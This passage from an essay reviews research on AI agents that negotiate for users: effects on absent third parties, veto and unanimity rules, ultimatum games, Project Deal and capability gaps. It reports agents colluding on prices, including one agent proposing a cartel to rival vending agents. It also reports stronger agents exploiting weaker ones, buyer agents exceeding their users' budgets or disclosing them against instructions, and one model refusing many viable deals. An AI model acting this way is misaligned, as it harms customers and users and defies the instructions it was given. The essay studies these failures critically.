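- A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not change or veto it.

All three ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same underlying instructions for playing the game. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help or play without it. Only the delegate, of the three, is a negotiating agent in the full sense.

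A trade between two players changes what the third can do. Suppose Ana buys Ben's green chips, which Chloe wanted and valued more than Ana does. The trade could hurt Chloe, who can no longer buy those chips from Ben, or help her, if Ana now has spare red chips that Chloe needs. Chloe resembles an absent third party because the trade affects her but she has no say in it.

But Chloe has protections that the neighbour lacks. As a player, she could refuse any trade offered to her and propose her own. Ana and Ben's trade also couldn't take away any of her chips or reduce their value to her, so at worst she missed an opportunity.

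Zhu and colleagues measured each player's gain as a fraction of the most the whole group could have gained. In earlier games without AI, the average player gained 0.179. In games where a delegate was available, players who used it for at least one proposal averaged 0.201, and those who never used it for a proposal averaged 0.218, though some of this second group may have used it to answer offers. The second group did better than the first, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the delegates had been taking advantage of people.

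The delegates' offers may explain this. People tend to propose cautious swaps, such as one chip for one chip. The delegates proposed larger, less symmetrical trades that were worth more to both sides, and they gave up a little of their user's gain on each trade, probably to get it accepted. Proposals that people made by hand also produced more joint surplus when a delegate was available than when an advisor or a coach was. Zhu and colleagues compare the delegate to a market maker, a trader whose steady supply of good offers makes it easier for everyone to trade.

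The statistical evidence for these gains is weak. The difference between 0.218 and 0.179 narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054), and by much more after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.16). The latest version of *Choose Your Agent* describes even the individual gains of players who used the delegate as only "suggestive".

They also warn that the delegates may not have caused the 0.218. Players chose whether to use one, and good bargainers may have preferred to play by hand. The games with an advisor support this suspicion. A comparable number of accepted, high-value trades in those games came from the AI, so players who didn't use the advisor should have benefited too, but they averaged 0.162, slightly below the baseline without AI.

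Even so, Zhu and colleagues present the result as a counterexample to the worry that AI agents will exploit people who have no AI. It is a reasonable counterexample for counterparties, because a player could turn down a delegate's offer, so the delegate had to make it attractive. It is much weaker evidence about people outside a trade. A player's average combines her gains from her own trades with the effect of other people's trades on her opportunities. Only that effect is an externality, and it could be negative even if she gained a lot from her own trades.

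The existing data could probably separate them. The experimenters know how much every chip was worth to every player, so they could calculate the most that the player left out of each trade could gain from further trades, before and after it. If delegates tend to buy up chips that someone else needs, her possible gain would fall after their trades.

### When sellers' agents agree on a price

Customers are the clearest example of people who can lose from a deal that agents make without them. Suppose two car parks next to a stadium compete for 100 drivers. Both charge $10 per car, and each car costs them $4 to accommodate, so together they make a profit of $600 on a match day. Their agents then agree to charge $14. Ten drivers go elsewhere, and the remaining 90 bring in a profit of $900. The car parks gain $300, but the 90 drivers pay $360 more and the ten who left also lose something, so the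 drivers lose more than the car parks gain.

A driver can refuse to park, so she is a counterparty when she buys a ticket. But she takes no part in the agreement that sets the price and can't veto it. Refusing helps her only if she has somewhere else to go, and an agreement between all the nearby car parks is designed to remove that option.

Sellers can also end up with high prices without agreeing on anything. If each car park can see the other's sign, each may expect a price cut today to bring a matching cut tomorrow, and so leave its price at $14. Economists call this tacit collusion. The drivers pay the same as they would under an agreement, but this isn't delegated bargaining because nobody has made or accepted an offer. Competition authorities also generally find it much easier to act against an agreement than against sellers who merely watch each other.

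*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), the best-known early study of language models as price setters, examines tacit collusion. Agents built on GPT-4 repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, where they could see past prices but could not send each other messages. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how far above. They apparently kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is more useful for showing that collusion can happen without communication than for predicting how current models behave.

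Agents that can write to each other can explicitly agree on prices. Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run simulated businesses, has a competitive test called Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run rival vending machines and can email each other. In February 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its competitors and that they had agreed. The agent's task was to make as much money as possible, and it proposed the agreement without anyone suggesting a cartel.

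One company's account of a striking episode doesn't establish how often agents behave this way, so I would not put much weight on it. The customers were simulated, and the test scores each agent by the money it ends up with, so the customers' losses don't appear in the result. Still, the harm to outsiders came from a negotiation, which makes the episode more relevant to the drivers than any dictator game.

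Each seller's power to refuse gives customers some protection, because a seller can gain by refusing. A car park that turns down the agreement and charges $12 could fill up while its rival stands half empty. This temptation to undercut is the main reason price agreements between people often break down. Agents that can send a hundred messages a day and check each other's prices every minute might keep an agreement going more easily, but their emails leave a written record that a regulator could read.

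The neighbour can't count on this kind of protection. A supplier that refuses to deliver at night gains nothing by letting her sleep, and the shop may find another supplier.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

None of these studies with AI agents gave two of them a choice between a harmless deal and one that paid both users more at an outsider's expense, and then measured what the outsider lost. The experiment would not be hard to run. Two agents, one for the shop and one for the supplier, could negotiate over deals A and B, with the right to pay each other, to pay the neighbour, or to walk away. Four versions would be enough to separate the main explanations:

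1. Night deliveries disturb nobody.
2. The contract mentions that the lorries pass a row of houses at three in the morning, but gives no figure for the harm.
3. Both agents' instructions state that night deliveries cost a neighbour $50 a week.
4. The neighbour has an agent of her own, and no night delivery can go ahead without its consent.

If agents chose B equally often whether or not the contract mentioned the houses, but switched to A when they read about the neighbour's $50 loss, they would have been overlooking her, and a sentence in their instructions might be enough to protect her. If they still chose B after reading about the loss, they would be treating it as not their concern, which is harder to fix. Comparing the results when her loss is stated with the results when she has a veto would show how much she gains from the power to refuse, much as comparing the dictator game with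 the ultimatum game does for the second player.

The size of the loss should vary too, because it reveals what an agent is trying to do. With the same payoffs as before, three simple rules lead to different choices:

| What the agent aims for | Neighbour would lose $10 | Neighbour would lose $50 |
|---|---|---|
| The most for the two users | B, without compensation | B, without compensation |
| The most for all three together | B, with or without compensation | A |
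| As much as possible for the users without making anyone worse off | B, with compensation | A |

Removing deal A would test how much of its user's money an agent will give up to protect the neighbour. With A available, sparing her costs each firm $10 a week. Without it, the agents can spare her only by making no deal, which costs each firm $60. Giving up $10 of a user's money to protect a stranger might seem considerate, but giving up $60 without asking might seem disloyal. The experiment should therefore record whether the agent told its user about the problem, as well as which deal it signed.

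Two comparisons would help interpret the results. In the first, a single agent would choose between A and B for both firms. This would test whether bargaining itself makes agents less considerate, as the market seems to have done to Bartling, Weber and Yao's buyers. In the second, pairs of people would negotiate the same contracts. Here the neighbour would have to be a real participant with real money to lose, perhaps $60 given at the start of the session, since people may not worry about harming a fictional character.

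Cost should not be an obstacle for the AI part. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often agents choose B would take about 390 negotiations in each version, and Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 for their study of user involvement. Getting enough variety in the contracts would be harder. Four hundred repetitions of the lorry story would show only what one model does about lorries, so the experiment would also need contracts that harm tenants, patients or a rival's employees, including some in which the harm is much less obvious than a lorry at three in the morning.

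## Whether the power to refuse makes deals fairer

If the neighbour had an agent with a veto over night deliveries, the agent would refuse deal B, which costs her $50 a week. The shop and the supplier would then settle for deal A, since day deliveries still pay them more than no deal. This works even if her agent argues badly and convinces nobody that sleep matters, as long as it refuses and the firms know that it will.

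### What a veto guarantees

A proposer who needs nobody's consent can pick whichever deal is best for it, but vetoes limit it to deals that the veto holders will accept. If uᵢ(x) is what party i gets from deal x, and bᵢ is its fallback payoff, the deal has to satisfy uᵢ(x) ≥ bᵢ for every party i with a veto. In practice, the proposer may need to offer slightly more. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, allows for the possibility that a party will reject a deal worth exactly its fallback, since a deal can also bring risk and effort.

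When three parties decide by majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote, so it can win over whichever party is easier to satisfy and ignore the other.

The power to refuse guarantees a party its fallback, but not a fair share of the gain. A party can credibly threaten to refuse an offer worse than its fallback, because refusing would leave it better off. Refusing a stingy offer that still beats the fallback would leave it worse off, so a proposer has less reason to believe that threat. People in ultimatum games often refuse such offers anyway, but an agent that only maximised its user's payoff would accept them unless the user had set a higher minimum in advance.

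Even the fallback is safe only if the party knows what it is worth, can tell how the offer compares with it, and refuses offers that fall short. The proposer also has to expect such refusals, or it will offer too little and the deal will fail. Everyone is then left with their fallback, which avoids exploitation but produces no gains.

### Majority rule and unanimity

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) compared groups that had a veto with groups that could be outvoted. In each game, three copies of the same language model bargained on behalf of three groups, and each copy had to do as well as it could for the group it represented. One copy, the agenda setter, made the final offer, and then all three voted on it. If the offer failed, every group got its fallback payoff.

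Ali began with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In 12 of the games the groups' interests conflicted, and exactly one of the eight possible plans was a compromise that would leave all three better off. The agenda setter made an opening offer, the other two made counteroffers, and the agenda setter then made the final offer. Ali ran each game under both voting rules, with two versions of the last stage, which gave 24 final votes per rule.

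| Result of the 24 final votes | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| A deal passed at one group's expense | 15 | 0 |
| A deal passed that helped everyone | 0 | 2 |
| No deal, so the fallback applied | 9 | 22 |

Unanimity prevented every harmful deal, meaning one that gives any group less than its fallback. Across the conflict games and six others in which the groups' interests agreed, it cut the rate of harmful deals by 41.7 percentage points and raised the payoff of the worst-off group by about 5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. But in the conflict games it did this almost entirely by stopping deals, not by producing better ones. When the groups' interests agreed, the agents passed the best plan every time, so they were able to reach agreement.

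The outvoted groups are the closest these games come to an absent third party, because they lost points under deals they had no power to stop. They had a representative who could speak, but there is no sign that this helped. In one version of the last stage, the agenda setter saw only which plans the others had nominated, and in the second version it also read their messages. The estimated effect of reading the messages was a 4.4-point reduction in its concessions, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1, so there may have been no effect.

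### One game in detail

Ali then cut the menu to four plans and switched to Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba. The representative whose group stood to lose could now publicly request a plan before the proposer made its only offer. These were the payoffs in one game:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group | Total | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (requested) | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 | 3 |
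| P2 (offered) | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 | 2 |
| P3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 | 0 |
| P4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 | 3 |

The proposer offered P2. The requesting group's representative voted no, the other two voted yes, and all three groups got the fallback.

The harmful plan, P2, has the largest total, 181 points against 169 for P1, so by joint surplus alone the veto blocked the best plan. Majority rule would have passed P2 by two votes to one, and the requesting group would have lost 9 points. P1 does better by the other standards. Its gains over the fallback are 10, 16 and 18 points, a Nash product of 2,880, while P4's gains of 16, 5 and 8 give 640. P1 also has the largest minimum gain of any plan.

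A selfish proposer who expected the veto would have offered P4, which would have given its own group 57 points, the most it could get with three yes votes. Because the proposer failed to foresee the refusal, it offered P2 and its group ended up with 41 points, 16 fewer. Even a veto that works perfectly gives limited protection, since the requesting group would gain 5 points from P4, compared with 16 from the plan it asked for.

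Ali's games didn't allow payments between the groups. With payments, the veto would have led to compensation for the requesting group instead of blocking P2. If the points were money, the proposer's group could pay the requesting group 22 from its share of P2, and the third group could add 7. The groups would then have 55, 62 and 64, each more than under P1.

### Refusals that the proposer did not expect

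The same thing happened in most of Ali's games. In the final experiment's 60 new games, the representative at risk always requested a plan that would help all three groups. Ali gave two copies of the proposer the same payoffs, the same request and the same reminder that an offer needed three yes votes, but showed only one copy how many groups would gain from each plan. That copy offered a plan that helped all three groups in 31 of the 60 games, compared with 6 for the other copy. All 37 of those offers passed, and the representative who stood to lose voted down the other 83.

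The proposer could have worked out the counts itself by comparing each plan with the fallback. So it had all the information it needed to predict the refusal, but usually didn't use it.

An earlier set of 60 games showed a bigger improvement, with the number of deals that helped everyone rising from 1 to 37. But in those games, only the copy with the counts had the extra reminder about the three votes, so the reminder may have contributed.

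Even 31 out of 60 is poor, because two of the four plans helped everyone and a proposer that picked at random would have offered one of them about half the time. Without the counts, the AI proposer did much worse than chance, probably because the plan that paid its own group most always harmed another group. A proposer that put the requested plan to a vote would have offered a plan that helped everyone in all 60 games.

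Another of Ali's tests supports this explanation. Ali replayed the GPT-4.1 negotiations, gave the proposer similar counts and told it to assume that voters support a gain and oppose a loss. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, it proposed the compromise nine times, compared with once under the standard instructions. Nobody voted on these offers, so they show only what the proposer would have proposed.

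Ali's results come from an artificial setting. One model played all three roles in each study, every payoff was known, and the proposer made a single final offer from a short menu. Ali also designed later studies in response to earlier results. For example, Ali had planned to run a new eight-plan study only if the test with the replayed negotiations reached a required score. It fell short, so Ali moved to four plans. The final result is still unlikely to be a fluke, because Ali fixed the main comparison before collecting the games, and 26 games produced a deal only with the counts and one only without them. But a simple count may help less when there are hundreds of possible contracts and nobody knows the other side's payoffs.

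### Whether agents refuse losing deals

Ali's voters had an easy task, because each saw its own group's payoff next to its fallback. Ali also used only models that had rejected every losing offer in a screening test. The 83 refusals out of 83 are therefore weak evidence about how other agents would behave.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in price negotiations against a computer program. In 600 of each model's 1,800 negotiations, the seller's minimum was higher than the buyer's maximum, so no price could suit both sides. The program never accepted a loss, so a deal was possible only if the model broke its own limit. Twelve models never made such a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. Some models, including GLM-5.1, proposed prices beyond their own limits, but these offers never led to a deal.

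This looks hard to reconcile with Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, where the weakest class of models accepted many loss-making contracts. GPT-4o-mini, which was tested in both studies, accepted no losing deals in Zhang and colleagues' test, but 36.2% of its negotiations in Liang and Xu's study ended in a contract that lost money for one side.

The likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues gave each agent a limit price, so it only had to compare two numbers, while Liang and Xu's buyers had to work out what a contract was worth when demand was uncertain. Suppose a buyer can resell goods at $60 each, expects demand to average 40 units, and is offered 40 units for $2,300. With the spread of demand that Liang and Xu used, the buyer would sell only about 36 units on average, because some would go unsold when demand was low and there would be only 40 to sell when it was high. Average revenue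 would be about $2,160, so the buyer would lose roughly $140. A buyer that ignored the uncertainty would multiply 40 by $60 and expect a $100 profit.

In 79% of the loss-making contracts that Liang and Xu examined, the buyer paid more than the goods would bring in. Sellers, who only had to check that the payment covered their costs, made fewer mistakes. The two models without a reasoning mode made nearly all the errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in the same weak class but could reason before answering, had an error rate of 2.9%. A current reasoning model will probably refuse a losing deal if it has the figures to recognise one. Users often don't provide those figures, and a person who has never thought about what she would do without a deal can't tell her agent what her fallback is worth.

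Agents can also fail by refusing too much. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini made no losing deals, but it closed only 52.2% of the deals that could have suited both sides, while every other model closed more than 90%. A user who checked only for losing deals would miss this.

### Language models in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game tests refusal with almost no arithmetic. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) changed the standard rules so that a responder who refused got 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. A responder who wants as many points as possible should then refuse an offer of 37 and accept one of 45. Bin Tareaf gave twelve open models a fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50 points, under both sets of rules.

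Only one model put its threshold in the right place, and it was the only one trained to reason. Two others moved their threshold part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never developed one. Another had a threshold only under the altered rules, but set it where people usually do in the standard game instead of at 40. It may have been copying a pattern from published experiments instead of basing the threshold on its own alternative. These models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf turned off any optional reasoning mode, so agents on frontier models may do much better.

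Factors unrelated to the fallback, such as the language of the instructions, can also affect refusal. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) reports that in a version of the game with several turns, agents reached a deal in 91.9% of games when instructed in English and 68.9% when instructed in Punjabi. Opening offers were about the same size, averaging 43 in English and 41 in Punjabi. Some of the extra refusals may have been misunderstandings.

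*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested refused more unfair offers after the experimenters induced sadness or disgust. Human responders react similarly, and the paper suggests the models may resemble them because the training data contains many descriptions of how people play this game. Making an agent sad does not change what its user gets if there is no deal.

### Accepting a poor deal

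An agent can avoid every losing deal and still do badly for both sides. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations over job offers and supply contracts. Each contract had five issues, and each agent had a private table of how many points every option was worth. Every case had a possible deal acceptable to both sides, so the experiment could not show whether agents would walk away when there was none.

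The agents agreed in 96.2% of negotiations, but their deals lost an average of 20.5% of the available joint value. A random contract acceptable to both sides would have lost 24.1%, only 3.6 percentage points more. Each contract included one issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome, but the agents failed to choose that outcome in 76.6% of deals. This is like an employer and a new recruit settling on an August start date when both wanted June.

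Each agent could have refused these contracts and asked for something better, but it would have needed to know that a better deal existed. The agents often misunderstood each other. When Li and colleagues had a model estimate the other side's minimum acceptable score from the transcript, its estimates were off by 22.9 points on average, although the true minimum was only 30% of the best possible score. An agent that misjudges this minimum so badly could easily make the same mistake as Ali's proposer, or give away more than it needs to.

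The power to refuse helps little here because the agents don't notice the problem. A user who reads the transcript will see a polite discussion that ended in agreement. The agents lost 21.6% of the joint value when they could lie about their priorities, only slightly more than the 19.5% they lost when they had to be honest.

### Three objections

Critics of vetoes can point out that a veto protects only the party that holds it. In Ali's game above, the third group's representative followed its instructions by voting for a plan that cost the requesting group 9 points, because its own group would gain 29. Human responders in Güth and van Damme's experiment were no more willing to give up money for the passive player. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical paper about agents that merge into ever larger alliances, points out that an alliance can be efficient for its members and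 a cartel to everybody else. The car parks in the earlier example each had a veto over their price agreement, and used it only to make sure that they both gained.

This is a good reason not to rely on the vetoes of the people in the negotiation, but it doesn't count against giving a veto to someone they might harm. Ali's losing groups didn't need the others' sympathy once all three votes were necessary. But somebody has to decide who is affected enough to have a veto, and the people already negotiating have a reason to keep that list short.

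Another objection is that a veto is worth little to someone with a poor fallback. Suppose the requesting group's fallback in Ali's game were 30 points instead of 42. P2 would then be a mutual gain, because it gives that group 33, and all three representatives would vote for it. The requesting group would gain 3 points while the others gained 36 and 29, even though P2 and the group's power to refuse had not changed.

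One response is to improve the fallback, for instance by finding a second buyer for someone selling a phone. The veto can also be more useful if its holders are willing to refuse an insulting offer even when refusing leaves them worse off, though an agent told to maximise its user's payoff won't do that. The objection has less force for outsiders like the neighbour, because they are fine without the deal.

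If the lorries already come at night, however, a veto over new contracts would give her nothing, and the firms could use their own vetoes to keep the old one. *Does the grand coalition form?* raises a related problem with agreements that members can leave only if everyone consents. In its model, such agreements never trap anyone, because nobody makes mistakes and circumstances never change, but the paper notes that this is not true in practice.

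The most practical objection to vetoes is that they block good deals. When Ali's groups needed unanimity, they got only the fallback in 22 of 24 conflict votes, although every menu contained a plan that would have helped them all. The problem grows with the number of parties. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six agents negotiate over projects such as a new airport. A deal had to satisfy at least five of them, including the two with vetoes. With the best instructions, GPT-4 agents reached such a deal in 81% of games, but satisfied all six in only 33%. Because GPT-4 is an old model, the gap between these rates matters more than the exact figures.

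*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports even worse results when three agents had to agree on exactly the same division of five tasks, which they did once in 24 attempts. This is weak evidence about the effect of requiring unanimity, because the model was small, the agents had only six rounds, and Albayaydh and Zhao found a flaw in how they had set up the comparison.

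But in Ali's two sets of Qwen games, the voters approved all 75 offers that helped everyone, and the party facing a loss vetoed all 165 that harmed it. The vetoes therefore didn't block any mutual gains. Where such gains were missed, the proposer had failed to offer them, so a better remedy might be to show it who would gain, or to let the other parties put their own plans to a vote. Similarly, if all six of Abdelnabi and colleagues' agents had held vetoes, the deals that failed would have been ones that left a party below its minimum, and those are good deals only if we don't count that party.

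This reply doesn't account for people who refuse a good deal to get a better one. Suppose the neighbour with thicker windows, who loses only $10 a week, demands $40 for her consent. The firms gain only $20 more from night deliveries than from day deliveries, so they would choose deal A, and everyone would miss out on a better arrangement. Ali's experiment could not produce such behaviour because each game ended after a single vote, so a representative who refused a gain had no chance of a better offer.

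*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) argues that decisions need the authorization of the people they affect, but accepts that unanimity is sometimes too slow or impossible. In those cases, it argues, a society may use a lower threshold but shouldn't call the result consent, because the rule binds some people who never agreed. That seems right. A rule that lets two groups overrule a third may be worth having if the gains are large and the losses small, but the third group still bears losses it didn't agree to.

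### Refusing on behalf of someone absent

None of these experiments let an agent refuse a deal on behalf of someone absent from the negotiation. Building such an agent looks technically feasible. If it knew what the neighbour would lose, it could compare each proposal with her fallback, as Ali's voters did. This comparison takes less skill than negotiating a supply contract.

People might also accept an agent's refusal. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people judged a refusal in the ultimatum game no less appropriate when a language model made it on a person's behalf than when a human did. They were less tolerant of low offers from a model in the dictator game, where nobody can refuse. But the model in the ultimatum game refused for the person it represented, and two firms may feel differently about an agent that blocks their contract to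 protect a third party.

Such a veto could be part of the software that carries messages between agents. Albayaydh and Zhao built a program that sits between two negotiators, checks each message against a list of rules and returns any that break them. Its current rules cover things such as whose turn it is, but someone could add one that rejects any delivery between eleven at night and six in the morning. Albayaydh and Zhao also apply a standard condition called individual rationality to the negotiating agents, under which none may end up worse off than with no deal. To protect the neighbour, this check would have to include her too, and would need an estimate of her loss.

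A fixed rule is predictable, so the firms' agents would know what to avoid, but it is also crude. A ban on night deliveries would stop the lorries even if the neighbour had thick windows and would gladly take $15 a week to allow them. An agent could accept that payment for her, but only if it knew how much the noise bothered her and had the authority to settle.

It is harder to decide who gives the agent its instructions. If the neighbour does, she is an ordinary user and no longer absent. This is probably the best answer when a deal affects a few people who are easy to find. But she would have a reason to overstate her loss. *The Axiom of Consent* discusses this problem for voting rules that give more weight to people with more at stake, and suggests relying on measures that others can check. For the lorries, one such measure might be the noise level at her bedroom window.

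When hundreds of people are affected, a residents' association or the local council could instruct one agent for all of them, but it would have to weigh their interests against each other. An association might accept $100 a week for a new playground while the family next to the loading bay is still kept awake. That family would be represented but no better off than before, so it might need a separate veto, or at least a right to the first share of the money.

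The shop and the supplier could also provide the agent themselves, perhaps as a setting in their negotiation software. This arrangement is the easiest to introduce but the least trustworthy, because they would choose the figure for the neighbour's loss and have a reason to set it low. A software company that earned a fee on each completed deal would have the same conflict of interest. A proxy veto is most useful when the people it protects, or someone who answers to them, can see what the agent has approved and change its instructions.

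The firms' agents would also have to learn to expect the veto. Ali's proposer knew that it needed three votes and still made offers that one group was certain to reject. If the shop's agent did the same, the neighbour could sleep undisturbed, but the two firms would have no contract, and each would lose the $50 a week it could have had from day deliveries. Telling both agents at the start which contracts the neighbour's agent would reject would take almost no effort and could prevent that.

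## How agents treat the other side, and what a stronger agent gains

A veto protects its holder from a loss but doesn't determine how much she gains. In the used car example, both sides gain at any price between $12,000 and $14,000. The seller's share of the $2,000 joint surplus, which *PieArena* calls her share of the pie, is 5% at $12,100 and 95% at $13,900.

In bargaining theory, patience often decides where in the range the price falls. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players take turns to make offers, and a deal loses some of its value to each of them with every round of delay. Suppose that a deal one round later is worth 90% as much to the buyer and 80% as much to the seller. If the buyer makes the first offer, his share is

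(1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.71

The buyer gets about $1,430 of the $2,000, and the seller gets about $570. If the seller were as patient as he is, his share would be only 53%. She can refuse in both cases, but she loses more by waiting when she is impatient.

An agent can also gain through skill, by guessing the other side's limit correctly or opening with a bolder offer. In the negotiations that Pan and colleagues simulated, agents that claimed more in their opening offer tended to earn more, with a typical correlation of 0.39.

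How agents divide the surplus is separate from whether they deal honestly. One buyer's agent can get the car for $12,100 by waiting, without saying anything false, while another can invent a rival seller and still pay $13,900.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents in a market with real goods. In December 2025, the company had its AI model Claude interview 69 employees in its San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee got $100 to spend and an agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system. Employees could not step in or approve a deal, so only their agents could refuse one. Anthropic says people should not use such agents this way in the real world.

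The same market ran four times in parallel. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that used Opus or one that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods their agents had traded in it. The agents in that run made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

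In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller also got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. One employee's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

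The bike and the two people were the same, so the $27 price difference only changed how the buyer and seller split the gains. The average employee bought and sold about 2.7 items in the real run. At the estimated price differences, being represented by Haiku throughout would have cost that person roughly $14, plus the gains from any deals Haiku failed to make. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be too high, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus may have found better opportunities.

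Employees couldn't make up the difference by telling their agents to bargain aggressively. Sellers who did got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview. Buyers who did paid no less.

The employees apparently didn't notice which model had served them better. After the trading, they saw their results from all four runs, without knowing which was real. They rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they had bought and sold with Opus, and 11 preferred the Haiku results.

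This is weaker evidence than it sounds. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a modest preference. The average fairness rating can also be near 4 because complaints in opposite directions cancel out. If the low end of the scale meant "unfair to the seller" and the high end "unfair to the buyer", a bad deal might score 3 for a Haiku seller and 5 for a Haiku buyer, which average to 4.

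But the employees could compare four results, which most users won't be able to do. Someone who sells a broken bike through an agent will usually see only one price, and $38 may seem reasonable.

### Capability raises the total and widens the gap

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared more than 30 models in over 5,000 games in which agents divided a set of items, negotiated a treaty, or decided which public projects to fund together. The researchers measured a model's capability mainly by its rating on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. More capable agents captured more of the available joint surplus and took more from weaker agents.

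Whether a stronger opponent is good for the weaker side depends on which of these effects is larger. Suppose two weak agents make a deal worth $100 and split it equally. One user then switches to a better agent, and the deal grows to $120. The other user is better off than before only if her share is more than about 42%. With a 60–40 split she gets $48, which is $2 less than before but still better than no deal.

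Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. They also report that the shift from fair to exploitative play already happens within the range of current frontier models.

Calling an agent "exploitative" requires a definition of a fair share. A Princeton senior thesis with the same title (2026) studied three similar games and used the Nash bargaining solution for items and treaties. For public projects, it used Lindahl cost sharing, in which people pay in proportion to how much they benefit. If a $900 playground is worth $800 to one family and $400 to another, the first pays $600 and the second $300. By this measure, an agent exploits the others when it ends up with more than the relevant rule would give it. Using a standard based on need could lead to a different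 conclusion about the same game.

The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in the item and treaty games, but in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' results, treaty bargaining was more stable across gaps in capability than the other two games. The general finding that stronger agents take more therefore seems safer than any claim about which negotiations are most dangerous for weak agents. Not every kind of extra capability helps, either. Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably improve its results, and *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that results in the most competitive games didn't rise steadily with capability.

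Some of the games had up to ten agents. The thesis's preliminary results with more than two agents suggest that a capable agent can keep or even increase its advantage by forming coalitions. An agent outside the coalition loses from a deal it didn't make. This is the closest these games come to an absent third party, though the excluded agent can still negotiate. Neither these games nor Project Deal measured effects on anybody outside the market.

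### Why a better model may still get a worse deal

In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, the most capable models captured 98.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 91.0% for the weakest class, so capability created value there too. But the company that made a model predicted who got that value better than the model's capability did.

When both agents ran on the same model, buyers got an average of 70% of the surplus with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. These differences between companies could outweigh capability. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other companies' flagship models. Within one company's range, the more capable model did better. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%.

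The agents' instructions mattered even more. They stated how much value each side lost with every round of delay, as in Rubinstein's model. When Liang and Xu changed the set-up, these figures accounted for 90% of the resulting variation in shares, and the model's capability was among the factors behind the other 10%. A firm can choose the figure it gives its agent, so a buyer who needs parts by Friday can have an agent that bargains as if it were in no hurry.

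A weaker party could use this to narrow the gap at no cost if it knew about the setting and the best value for its model and role. The tactic also makes it hard to separate how a deal is divided from whether the negotiation is honest, because the agent may believe what it writes about being in no hurry while the user who wrote its instructions knows it is false.

### Broken budgets and overpayment

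Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested nine models that are now old: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and the 7B and 14B versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The agents haggled over electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the budget.

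To measure how a gap in ability between agents affects the price, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 negotiate with itself, then replaced one side with a weaker model and compared the prices.

| Weaker model | Extra that it paid as buyer | Drop in price when it was the seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

The figures compare sale prices, so the percentage loss of profit could be much larger. A dealer who sells a $20,000 car for 7% less loses $1,400, nearly half her profit if the car cost her $17,000. The percentages are also weak evidence about small purchases. The average payment was over $1.4 million, so property dominated the results.

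Some of these agents also spent more than their users' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and the more capable o3 and o4-mini in almost 3%. All of these violations happened when the budget was below the retail price, so the users at risk were those with the least money.

When the user's budget was 20% above the retail price, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than the retail price. In a typical case, the seller's agent asked early on what the buyer could spend. The buyer's agent told it, although its instructions said not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The seller's agent then quoted a price close to the budget, and the buyer's agent accepted.

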